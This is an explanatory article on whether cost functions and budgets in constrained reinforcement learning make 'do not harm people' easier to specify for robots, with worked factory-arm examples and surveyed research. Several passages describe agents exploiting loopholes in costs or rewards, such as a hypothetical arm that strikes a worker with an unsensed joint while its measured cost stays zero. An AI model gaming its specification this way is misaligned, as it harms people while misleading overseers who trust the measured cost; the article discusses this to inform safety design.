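# Do cost functions and budgets make "do not harm people" easier to specify for robots, or only move the problem?

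## Rewards, penalties, cost functions and budgets

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Researchers have used the method to reach superhuman play at Go and to control complex robots. A robot that learns this way tends towards whatever behaviour earns the highest total, so its designer also has to express "do not harm people" in numbers.

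Designers commonly discourage a robot from harming people in one of two ways. They can subtract points for harmful behaviour from the points the robot earns for its work, or they can count harmful behaviour separately and set a limit on the count. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed the separate count as the standard for research on safe learning. Sceptics reply that somebody still has to decide what to count and how much of it to allow.

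### How an agent learns from reward

Suppose a robot arm assembles parts. At every time step, perhaps a fraction of a second, its software reads the state of the arm and its surroundings (joint angles, the position of the next part, possibly the position of a nearby worker) and issues an action, such as a motor command. The reward function then returns a number, r, which might be 1 when the arm finishes a part and 0 otherwise. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. In current work it is normally a neural network with many adjustable parameters. It may be partly random, giving each possible action a probability.

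To train a policy, the software runs it for a while, records which actions came before high or low total rewards, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make the better actions more likely. It then repeats the process many times with the updated policy. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots for 35 million time steps per run.

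Nobody shows the arm the right movements, which makes the method appealing because people can often tell good work from bad without being able to write down how to do it. It also means that anything missing from the reward has no influence on what the arm learns. If the reward counts only finished parts, knocking a worker's elbow affects what the arm learns only if it slows production.

A robot can also be dangerous early in its training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated environments for safety research, describes a factory arm that at first flails at random, because it has learned nothing yet, and could hit people working nearby. A barrier or an automatic shut-off would protect them, but OpenAI was concerned with systems that operate under a wider range of conditions, where simple physical measures are not always possible. Engineers do most training in simulation,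 where flailing hurts nobody, but the trained policy may still control a robot that works near people.

### Two ways to write "avoid this"

Both ways need a cost function, c, which is a signal, separate from reward, that counts unwanted events or states. The simplest kind is an indicator cost, which is 1 when a listed event occurs and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues use indicator costs by default. For instance, their simulated robots incur a cost of 1 in a time step when they touch a fragile object or enter a marked danger zone. In their experiments, an unsafe interaction counts the same whatever its source.

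In the penalty form, the designer picks a penalty weight, λ (the Greek letter lambda), and trains the agent to find the policy π that will

maximize E[ Σₜ (rₜ − λcₜ) ]

Here t numbers the time steps, and rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t. Σₜ adds them up over an episode, which is one complete run, such as a working shift. E is the expected value, the average over many episodes, used because the surroundings and the policy's behavior can vary between episodes. The penalty weight λ is the fixed amount that the designer subtracts from the reward for each unit of cost. If the robot gets one point per part and λ = 10, one contact with a worker cancels the reward for ten parts.

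The budget form has no price in it. The agent must find the policy π that will

maximize E[ Σₜ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σₜ cₜ ] ≤ d

where d is the budget, the limit that a person sets on accumulated cost. Papers also call it the threshold or the cost limit. The whole problem goes by the name of constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of reinforcement learning: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with its own budget. Many papers also multiply the reward and cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1, so that later events weigh less. Ray and colleagues leave the discount out of their experiments, and the formulas here do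 the same.

Ray and colleagues describe the budget d as "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that a person fixes before training. In research it is often well above zero. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for comparing safe-learning methods, counts a policy as safe when its average cost per episode over 128 test episodes is below 25. Spoor and colleagues used budgets of 10 and 25 for navigation tasks, and 25 and 400 for tasks in which the robot has to limit its speed.

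The E on the cost side means that the budget limits average cost, so a policy that averages one contact per shift meets a budget of 1 even if some shifts have three contacts and others have none. Designers who want something stricter can write a different constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) review seven common forms in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. These include a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, a cap on expected cost at each separate time step, and a cap on total cost that must hold with probability 1. They count a cap on expected total cost among the most popular, partly because expected total cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward and so fits easily into existing algorithms.

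### How a Lagrange multiplier meets a budget

Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms maximize a single number and can't directly handle a separate limit. The usual remedy is to turn the budget back into a penalty and let the training algorithm adjust the penalty's weight until the policy meets the budget. This weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, and it too is written λ.

The procedure alternates between two steps. The algorithm first improves the policy on the combined score r − λc, just as it would with a fixed penalty. Then it measures the average cost per episode and updates the multiplier:

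new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (measured cost − d))

The step size η (eta) is positive and controls how fast λ changes. While the measured cost exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive and λ rises, so unwanted events weigh more in the next round and the policy moves away from them. When the cost is below the budget, the bracket is negative and λ falls, which lets the policy recover some reward. The max keeps λ from going negative, which would reward the agent for causing cost. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

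This makes penalties and budgets more similar than they look. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a fixed penalty is the special case in which the step size is zero, so the multiplier stays at its starting value. The designer fixes the weight when using a penalty and the amount of cost when using a budget, and accepts whatever value the other takes. For some budgets, however, no fixed weight selects the same behaviour.

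*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as a frequent choice for constrained problems. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) states that with unlimited data it converges to the best policy within the budget. Real training runs have limited data, so they may not reach that policy.

### A factory arm beside a worker

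Suppose a robot arm works next to a person and has three modes. On an average shift, Fast makes 100 parts and touches the worker 4 times, Careful makes 80 parts and touches the worker once, and Slow makes 60 parts without touching the worker. The arm earns one point per part unless the column is labelled otherwise. Each score is the points for parts minus λ times the number of contacts, and the highest score in each column is in bold.

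| Way of working | Parts | Contacts | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 25 | Score at λ = 10, two points per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 4 | **80** | 60 | 0 | **160** |
| Careful | 80 | 1 | 75 | **70** | 55 | 150 |
| Slow | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | **60** | 120 |

Moving from Fast to Careful gives up 20 parts and avoids 3 contacts, so it raises the score only when the penalty per contact is above 20/3, or about 6.7 points. Moving from Careful to Slow gives up another 20 parts to avoid a single contact, so it raises the score only when the penalty is above 20 points. Fast therefore scores highest with a penalty below about 6.7, Careful with one between 6.7 and 20, and Slow with one above 20. A budget of 1 contact rules out Fast, and Careful makes more parts than Slow, so the budget selects Careful.

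Now suppose somebody changes the reward to two points per part. Nothing on the factory floor is different, but the dividing lines move to about 13.3 and 40. A penalty of 10, which used to select Careful, now selects Fast, and the worker gets four contacts per shift instead of one. The budget of 1 still selects Careful. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) states the general rule that multiplying every reward by a constant doesn't change the best policy within the budget, but the multiplier that produces that policy has to grow by the same factor.

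The arm also shows how a multiplier works. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 1, and the algorithm updates λ after every shift. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the arm switches at once to whichever way of working scores highest. With one point per part, it begins with Fast, which is 3 contacts over the budget of 1, so λ rises to 3. Fast still scores highest, so λ rises to 6 and then to 9, where Careful scores highest. The cost now equals the budget, so λ stops changing. With two points per part, λ rises through 3, 6, 9 and 12 to 15 before Careful scores highest. The arm still ends up on Careful, but it has spent five shifts on Fast instead of three, and the worker has taken 20 contacts instead of 12. So the scale of the reward still matters during training. Stooke and colleagues found the same thing in simulation, where scaling rewards up or down by a factor of ten changed the course of training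 dramatically until they added a correction that rebalances reward against cost.

With a budget of 2, the multiplier climbs to 8 and the arm switches to Careful, which is one contact under budget. So λ falls to 7 and then to 6, the arm returns to Fast, and λ jumps back to 8. The arm then keeps repeating two Careful shifts and one Fast shift. It averages exactly 2 contacts per shift, but every third shift has 4. Training with neural networks is much noisier, but Stooke and colleagues saw costs overshoot or oscillate in most of the simulated environments where they tried the ordinary update. They damped the swings by making the multiplier also respond to the current size of the excess and to how fast the cost was rising.

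### What the example takes for granted

A real designer does not have the information in the table. Anyone who had it could order the arm to work in the Careful way, with no penalty or budget. The figures for parts and contacts become known only through training, so the designer has to choose a λ or a d before knowing what it will produce.

The example also assumes that "contact" is the right thing to count. A brush against a sleeve and a crushed hand both add 1. However, according to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2:2025 distinguishes contact that clamps a part of the body from contact that only pushes it, and sets limits on pressure and force. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, has an annex of limits for both kinds of contact. If the four contacts under Fast were light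 pushes and the one contact under Careful trapped the worker's fingers, Careful could easily be more dangerous, but the budget of 1 or a penalty of 10 would still select it.

The mathematics does not produce the budget of 1 contact per shift, so someone has to choose it. An arm that makes one contact per shift, and works two shifts a day for 250 days a year, touches people 500 times a year. A budget of 0 would select Slow, which prevents all of those contacts but makes 20 fewer parts per shift. Whoever sets the budget at 1 instead of 0 accepts the contacts in exchange for the extra parts, even if they did not think of the choice that way.

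*Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, warns that people still often have to set the multiplier's starting value and step size by hand, and that results are sensitive to both. If these values are too high, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too low, it may exceed the budget. Ramirez and colleagues consider a badly chosen step size less serious than a badly chosen penalty weight, because the step size affects how well the algorithm solves the problem but doesn't change the problem itself.

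With the budget, the designer of the arm did not have to say how many points a contact is worth, or revise that figure when the points per part doubled. The designer still had to decide to count contacts, to limit their average per shift, and to set that limit at one.

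## The case that a cost function and a budget are easier to state

The modern argument for budgets dates from 2019, when Ray and colleagues proposed that people state safety requirements separately from the task description and write them as limits on cost. Altman had already set out the mathematics in a 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes. Ray and colleagues did not recommend a particular training algorithm. Much of their case rests on what a designer can know before training starts.

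### Safety as avoiding hazards

In engineering, making a system safe mostly means keeping it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. An engineer fits a guard to a saw without first working out how much output would justify an injury. Ray and colleagues argue that robots should be made safe in the same way, and they cite NASA's safety practice as an example. A cost function puts the engineer's list of hazards into a form that a learning algorithm can use, and the budget sets how much exposure to them is acceptable.

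They also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. Suppose a robot incurs cost for time spent within a metre of a worker, and a few seconds per shift are harmless. Under a fixed penalty, the robot keeps giving up work to cut those seconds whenever the penalty it avoids exceeds the reward it loses. Under a budget, it has no incentive to reduce cost below the limit and can put the rest of its effort into the task. For this reason, they prefer budgets to multi-objective reinforcement learning, which also scores the task and safety separately but has no standard way to mark a saturation point.

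The argument fits time spent near a person better than it fits injuries. Fewer injuries are always better, so the saturation point for injuries is presumably zero.

### Fixing the fine or fixing the collision rate

A designer who uses a penalty has to convert a desired level of safety into a number of points. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can check this conversion before training. For the factory arm, the right range of penalties depended on figures that only training could supply. The robot learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing useful if it is too large, because it can avoid hitting anyone by standing still. Ray and colleagues cite three earlier papers that report these problems in practice.

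OpenAI made the same point with its example of a self-driving car that is fined for collisions. Suppose that reckless driving lets the car finish four extra trips a day at $20 each and causes one extra collision every ten days. The car then earns $800 in extra fares for each extra collision, so reckless driving is still profitable with a $500 fine. A $1,000 fine would make it unprofitable, but the designer would first have to find out about the $800. OpenAI reports that it has seen agents without constraints make this kind of trade-off.

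A designer who instead sets an acceptable collision rate does not need to know about the $800. As OpenAI puts it, "we pick outcomes", and the algorithm finds the trade-offs that produce them. People outside machine learning also already discuss collision rates, and OpenAI suggests matching the car's behaviour to traffic safety standards. No such standard exists for how many points to subtract from a particular reward function. Ramirez and colleagues extended the case against fixed penalties in 2025.

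Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty, even one that eventually produces a safe policy, puts no limit on the harm the robot does while it is learning. They hold that budgets solve this problem if the algorithm keeps to them throughout training.

Their own experiments only partly support this. They trained simulated robots on 18 tasks, first with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, without information about costs, and then with a version of PPO that used a Lagrange multiplier. By the end of training, the multiplier had removed about 97% of the cost in excess of the budget. Over the whole of training, the robots still incurred about a quarter as much cost per time step as they did under plain PPO, partly because the budget permitted some cost and partly because the multiplier increases only after cost exceeds the budget. They also earned only 24% as much reward as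 under plain PPO.

### Budgets that read as frequencies

A budget of 25 units of cost per episode is not obviously easier to choose than a penalty of 25 points. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to make budgets easier to understand. The researchers worked with the video game company Ubisoft on characters that learn to move around a game world, and they wanted to let designers say directly how often a character may do something.

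The researchers first tested how hard it is to get the required behavior by adding penalties to the reward. In a small simulated world called Arena, an agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. For each requirement they tried seven penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven agents met it and several also navigated well. With the marker and lava requirements, 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

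Their alternative uses only indicator costs. If an episode has T time steps and the event occurs in a fraction p of them, the total cost is T × p. A budget of d therefore means

p ≤ d / T

so in an episode of 1,000 steps, a budget of 10 allows the event 1% of the time. (When the algorithm discounts later costs, the sum of the discount factors takes the place of T.) The designer writes down the 1% and never has to think about the 10. Roy and colleagues contrast this with an earlier project whose authors had to train an agent without constraints just to see what range of costs was normal before they could pick a budget.

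Indicator costs also make it easy to specify the opposite behaviour, by replacing c with 1 − c. Changing a penalty into a bonus is riskier, because an agent that receives a bonus at every step may prolong the episode, while one that receives a penalty at every step may try to end it early.

Stating several limits turned out to be easier than training an agent to meet them. While an agent is over budget, its Lagrange multiplier keeps growing, and a very large multiplier can wreck the learning process. Roy and colleagues therefore made the weights share a fixed total:

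λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

Here λₖ is the weight on cost k, zₖ is a number that training raises while that cost is over budget, and a₀ reserves a share for the reward. The weights on the costs and the reward always add up to 1. To test this, the researchers gave an agent the impossible instruction never to touch the ground, then replaced it with an achievable one after 7.5 million steps. Learning had collapsed by then with ordinary multipliers, but it stayed stable when the weights had to add up to 1.

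When the weights share a fixed total, an agent that is over budget on several costs has almost no weight left for its task. With five limits at once, the agent in Arena learned to respect all of them but failed to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues fixed this by also requiring the agent to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. While it fell short, the multiplier for this success requirement also served as the weight on the main reward. They call this a bootstrap constraint. With it, the agent met all five limits and learned to reach the goal, and it learned faster than with an ordinary success requirement.

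They then moved to OpenWorld, a much larger map with buildings, mountains and pads that throw the agent into the air. Training took up to 50 million steps, against 10 million for five limits in Arena, and the agent again completed the task within its limits. These are the limits they set, as shares of time steps except in the last row:

| Behaviour | Arena | OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the marker | at most 10% | at most 10% |
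| Off the ground | at most 40% | at most 40% |
| In lava | at most 1% | at most 0.1% |
| Above the speed limit | at most 1% | no limit set |
| Below the minimum energy | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| Episodes that reach the goal | at least 99% | at least 80% |

Anyone can read this table and disagree with it, which is not true of a list of penalty weights. The experiments are less conclusive about the total effort saved. Each agent in the penalty searches got 3 million steps, fewer than the agents with five budgets got. The training algorithm also has its own settings. Ubisoft says in a post about the work that moving to OpenWorld needed no change to the Lagrangian method's settings, but the paper's appendices list a multiplier step size of 0.03 for Arena and 0.00005 for OpenWorld.

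The same post concedes that someone must still define the cost functions and thresholds in a constrained problem. It suggests a limit of 10% on jumping, so that a character jumps when it must but not all the time, whereas the experiments allowed 40% of steps off the ground. Both figures are easy to understand, but they rest only on the designer's judgement. The method also assumes that software can detect the unwanted event, as a game engine can always detect whether a character is standing in lava.

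### What the user needs to know

The day after OpenAI published its post, *Science* published a related argument about machine learning in general. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues argue that the user of a learning algorithm, who may be a doctor or an engineer with no training in statistics, should only have to say what counts as undesirable behaviour and how large a chance of it is tolerable. The person who writes the algorithm should make sure it stays within those limits.

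One of their examples is a user who wants a robot never to harm a human. A neural network controls the robot, and the user can't tell which of its settings would lead to harm, so they can't exclude those settings in advance. Adding a penalty for harm doesn't exclude them either, because training on limited data often produces a policy that is not the best available and may still hurt people.

Thomas and colleagues ask instead for algorithms that satisfy

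Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the training data, a is the algorithm and a(D) is the policy that it produces. The user supplies g, a measure that comes out above zero when the policy's behaviour is unacceptable, and δ (delta), the tolerated probability of getting such a policy. They call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Their versions split the data in two, use one part to choose a promising policy and test that policy on the other part. If the test does not give enough confidence that the policy is acceptable, the algorithm reports that it has found no solution.

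For reinforcement learning, their measure g compares a new policy with the current one, and the limit is that undesirable behaviour must not become more common. The user can mark each recorded episode as containing the behaviour or not, which requires recognising harm when they see it but not predicting which policies will cause it.

The Seldonian algorithm was tested on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, for whom the policy set the insulin dose before each meal. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can be fatal. A standard algorithm, whose reward included a penalty for low blood sugar, often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. In 200 trials the Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy, and it could improve on the original policy with between one and five months of data. The standard algorithm lacked both the separate limit and the final test,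 so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

In another test, they predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, on average. The Seldonian method kept the gap between the average errors for men and women within a limit of 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%.

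Thomas and colleagues also explain why such a limit is easier to choose than a penalty weight. In a made-up hiring problem, software predicts applicants' ability on a scale from −3 to 3, and the user wants the average error for two groups to differ by no more than 0.1. That limit is in the same units as the predictions, so the user can judge whether it is strict enough. To get the same result with a penalty, the user would need a weight of about 4.9. The researchers found that weight by simulating 1,000 sets of applicants, but a real employer has only one set.

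The tolerated probability δ is different from the budget d. Setting δ at 0.05 means accepting a 5% chance that training produces a policy that breaks the user's limit, whatever that limit is. This does not allow a robot to hurt people 5% of the time. Thomas and colleagues also state that their method does not give machines human values or prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never thought of.

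### Limits in joules and radians per second

Researchers who build walking robots have since taken up this argument, mainly to reduce their own work. A walking robot's reward function often has ten or more terms, such as speed, balance, smooth movement and low energy use, and tuning their weights can take months. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) kept three reward terms and turned the rest into more than ten constraints. They trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, adjusting only one reward coefficient between robots.

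Many of the limits Kim and colleagues set required little thought. The limits on joint angle, speed and torque came from the motors' specifications, and software could read them from the file that describes the robot. Other constraints kept the robot's body from hitting the ground or itself. Kim and colleagues would have liked to set some of these limits at zero, but zero was hard to satisfy when the robot's behaviour is partly random, so they used small positive numbers.

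*ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares limits and penalties more directly. The researchers wanted a humanoid robot 70 centimetres tall to walk using less energy. They first tried nine penalty weights for energy use. Low weights saved little energy, high weights made the robot fall, and no weight in between gave a satisfactory balance. They then replaced the penalty with an energy budget. Their earlier controller used about 100 joules in a 24-second episode, so they tried budgets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and chose 60. On the real robot, the motors drew 1.75 watts on average, compared with 3.91 watts with a controller trained on a single reward function.

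Huang and colleagues still had to search for the right budget, but they had an obvious starting point and a meaningful scale, and five attempts were enough. An engineer choosing a weight on energy, such as −0.03, has no such guidance.

Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) did the same for jerky movement in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*. They capped joint speed at 1.5 radians per second in the arms and 10 in the legs and waist, and also capped acceleration, torque and sudden changes of command. They took these numbers from measurements of an existing controller. One set of limits worked on carpet, grass, gravel, and uphill and downhill slopes, and the robot's arms accelerated less than half as much as they did with a reward for smoothness. In simulation, though, the robot with the smoothness reward came close to the constrained one. It exceeded the limits in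 at most 0.31% of time steps and followed speed commands about as well. The researchers acknowledge that they picked the limits by hand and that other hardware may need different ones.

*Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) also says that constraints reduce the work of designing rewards. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) says constrained controllers are easier to interpret and tune because their limits are in physical units. It adds that common training methods become complicated and unstable as the number of constraints grows. Huang and colleagues saw this when they increased the number of constraints from two to five. Their robot stayed upright for much less time, and none of the algorithms they tried kept collisions between parts of its body within the limit.

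All of these limits protect the robot or its battery, and manufacturers know what a joint can withstand. The nearest equivalents for harm to people are the pressure and force limits that ISO publishes for contact between robots and workers. A designer could write those into a cost function much the same way.

### Separating "dos" from "don'ts"

Ray and colleagues anticipate the objection that a cost function only moves the problem. Somebody has to write the cost function, an error in it could make the robot unsafe, and many safety researchers would rather learn what people want from human data than rely on hand-written rules. They reply that the two approaches work together. A method that learns a reward function from people's judgements, for example by asking which of two behaviours they prefer, can learn a cost function in the same way.

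Ray and colleagues also conjecture that safety requirements would be easier to learn if a reward function held the "dos" and separate cost functions held the "don'ts". Learning algorithms generally need less data when they can use a problem's structure to narrow their search, and Ray and colleagues regard this division as useful structure. They expect robots to meet requirements more reliably when the requirements are separate. Their experiments test neither idea, because the costs are written by hand.

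They also conjecture that learned costs will carry over between tasks. A reward function for assembling one product contains little about how to assemble a different one, but a cost for "do not physically strike a human" applies to both. This is plausible for two jobs on the same assembly line, but less so for a robot that gives massages. Where it holds, a factory with ten robot jobs could write and check one cost function for striking people and use it in all ten, whereas a penalty would need a suitable weight for each job's reward function.

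## The case that the problem has only been moved

The main objection to budgets is that the cost function may itself be wrong. Ray and colleagues record this objection in the same paper that argues for budgets. It comes from research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system behave as its user intends. Alignment failures in reinforcement learning often begin with a reward function that looks right but is slightly wrong, so the agent earns a high total reward by doing something nobody wanted. A cost function can be wrong in the same way, and the agent may then be unsafe even though it stays within its budget. In that case, constrained learning would be "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". A factory that uses one cost function for ten robot jobs would also repeat any mistake in it across all ten.

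Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2019) wrote in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* that agents often learn to exploit loopholes and errors in the reward, and that constraints may solve this. Critics reply that a cost function can also have loopholes and errors.

Ray and colleagues note that a hand-written specification can leave out some unsafe behaviour or accidentally encourage harm. Their own simulated tasks contain a deliberate omission. In the easier version of one navigation task, hitting a vase incurs no cost, so a robot could knock it over in every episode and still meet a budget of 0. In the harder version, hitting a vase has a cost of 1. To see how a cost could accidentally encourage harm, suppose a robot arm incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends within a metre of a worker. It can reduce that cost by swinging past the worker faster.

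### Three choices

A designer who turns "do not harm people" into numbers has to decide what counts as harm, how much of it to tolerate, and how heavily to weigh it against the robot's work. The cost function c defines what counts as harm with either a penalty or a budget. The designer directly sets only one of the other two, the weight λ with a penalty or the tolerated amount d with a budget. Switching from a penalty to a budget therefore replaces λ with d and leaves c, including any errors in it, unchanged.

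In OpenAI's self-driving car example, training adjusts the penalty for collisions but not the definition of a collision. If the software counts only physical contact as a collision, the car can force a cyclist off the road without touching them, and neither a higher penalty nor a lower permitted collision rate will prevent it.

The factory arm shows the same thing. Fast made 100 parts per shift with 4 contacts, Careful made 80 with 1, and Slow made 60 with none. A fourth way of working, Elbow, would make 95 parts and hit the worker 6 times with the arm's elbow joint, which has no contact sensor. Its measured cost would be 0, so it would score 95 points whatever the penalty. It would always beat Careful and Slow, and it would beat Fast when the penalty is above 1.25 points per contact. Elbow would also meet every budget, including 0, so tightening the budget from 4 to 0 would move the arm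 from Fast to Elbow and raise the true number of contacts from 4 to 6.

### As hard to write as a reward?

Ray and colleagues observe that cost functions can express a vast range of limits on behaviour. They derive this from the reward hypothesis, a claim in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook that reward functions can describe "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". They present this as a strength, but it also supports the critics' case. Cost and reward functions both give a number for every state and action, which the algorithm adds up over an episode, and a cost function with a minus sign in front is a reward function. So whatever makes it hard to write a reward that captures harm to people should also make it hard to write a cost that does.

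There are also many cost functions to choose from. Suppose we describe a robot's situation with ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether a person is within reach and whether the gripper is closed. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations. An indicator cost assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible indicator costs, a number with 309 digits. The mathematics of constrained learning works equally well with any of them, including those that misrepresent harm.

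This doesn't prove that any particular cost is hard to write. A language that can express a tax code can also express a simple command like "stop". The designers at Ubisoft concede that somebody must define the costs, but they had no trouble defining one for being "in lava" in a video game.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) argues that writing an informative cost function has the same problems as designing a reward, because it is hard to put a number on the risk of being near an unsafe state. Researchers therefore use indicator costs instead, which carry little information. A robot that drives into a wall incurs a cost of 1 on impact and 0 a centimetre earlier, so it has to hit walls many times before it learns to keep clear of them.

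Marchesini and colleagues replace the indicator cost with rules. Each rule specifies a range of sensor readings and an action to avoid within that range, such as driving forward at a certain speed when an obstacle is close ahead. During training, the software samples situations from the range and calculates how often the policy picks the forbidden action. If the policy drives forward in 30 of 100 sampled situations, the penalty is 0.3. In simulated navigation and standard benchmark tasks, this method produced much less unsafe behaviour than methods that used indicator costs.

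However, people have to write the rules, and Marchesini and colleagues say it is not uncommon for a robot to reach an unsafe state that no rule covers. Their software then adds a rule for the area around that state, but only after the robot has hit something. They also say rules are hard to write for a robot with unknown dynamics. So in this case the more informative signal required more specification by hand.

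### Constraints as part of the objective

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, took a similar view of constraints in a LessWrong discussion under the post *Exploring safe exploration*. Hubinger generally counts them as part of the base objective (the objective that training optimises), "only specified slightly differently". On this view, constrained learning belongs mainly with reward design and outer alignment, the problem of writing an objective that matches what people want. Hubinger allowed that it also has a role in safe exploration, because it can restrict what an agent tries while learning.

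The Lagrangian method fits this description, because the budget affects the policy only by changing λ.

In the same discussion, Aray, who had worked on Safety Gym, doubted that there is a sharp boundary between accidents and other behaviour, and expected, without much confidence, a smooth spectrum between what people want and what they don't. A robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, while wearing out its joints through the way it moves isn't an accident but is still something its owner would like it to avoid. A designer could give wear its own cost and budget or subtract a little reward for it, and the formalism gives no rule for choosing. This makes the division into "dos" and "don'ts" look less natural than Ray and colleagues suggest.

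In December 2019, the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, published an opinion on Safety Gym by a contributor named Flo, who repeated the worry that constrained learning may only shift the difficulty of correct specification from the reward to the cost. Flo was still somewhat optimistic, because people often seem to think in terms of limits rather than exact trade-offs. For example, it is more natural to say "be home by ten" than to specify how bad each minute of lateness is. Flo also wondered whether wider use of constraints would produce more examples of the "nearest unblocked strategy", in which an agent blocked from one action takes the most similar action that is still allowed.

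Rohin Shah raised a different problem, which would remain even if the cost function were perfect. At the start of training, the policy contains no information about the constraints, so the agent has to violate them to learn what they are. A robot with a budget of 0 for striking people would still have to strike some, real or simulated, to learn what to avoid. Shah concluded that avoiding all violations during training requires another source of information, such as an overseer who blocks dangerous actions. Shah was unsure how much this matters in the long term, because Shah worried more about AI systems whose goals conflict with people's than about systems that don't know what people want.

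### Calculating the penalty instead

If the main problem with penalties is choosing λ, a method that calculates λ would remove much of the reason to use a budget. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a formula for a large enough penalty, given a set of unsafe states. In the version of the task used for training, a robot that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses P points at every step from then on. Some earlier actions make entering an unsafe state unavoidable, for example by leaving the robot moving too fast to brake in time. H is the largest number of steps that can pass between such an action and the unsafe state.

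At best, a doomed robot earns the maximum reward for H steps and then loses P points per step forever. At worst, a robot that stays safe earns the minimum reward forever. The safe robot comes out ahead if

P > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step and γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, any penalty above about 0.11 points per step is enough. If H is 100, the figure is about 1.73, because the robot can collect reward for longer before the penalty starts. Doubling all these rewards doubles the penalty required. A designer who recalculated the penalty would therefore avoid what happened to the factory arm when the points per part doubled.

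The formula assumes that each action has a single predictable outcome. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), short for "reward-only safe reinforcement learning", deals with uncertain outcomes. It argues that a reward function is enough to make an agent safe, and that penalties and cost functions can both become harder to design as the problem becomes more complex.

They look for what they call the Minmax penalty, the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes the highest-scoring policy as safe as possible. "As safe as possible" means that no other policy has a lower probability of ending in an unsafe state, and the penalty has to achieve this whatever the task's rewards are. They prove that any penalty larger than the following is enough:

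(r_max − r_min) × T / Δ

Here T is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish an episode. Δ (delta) is the smallest nonzero difference that the choice of policy can make to the probability of ending in an unsafe state. A riskier policy could earn at most (r_max − r_min) × T in extra reward. Dividing by Δ makes the penalty so large that even the smallest possible increase in risk reduces the total reward by more than that, on average. If rewards range from 0 to 1, T is 1,000 steps and Δ is one percentage point, the penalty is 100,000 points.

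Nangue Tasse and colleagues also prove that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in all cases. They therefore use an approximation, described in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026). Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already estimate how much reward the agent will collect from each state onwards. The software tracks the highest and lowest of these estimates and uses the difference as the penalty. If the estimates range from −20 to 80, the penalty is 100. The designer doesn't have to choose a weight or tune any new settings.

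In the first experiments, an agent crossed a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava, and a "slip probability" set how much randomness affected its moves. With no slipping, a relatively small penalty was enough. As the slip probability rose towards 0.5, the software learned a larger penalty and the agent took a longer, safer route. The agent still fell in more often, because it started right next to the lava.

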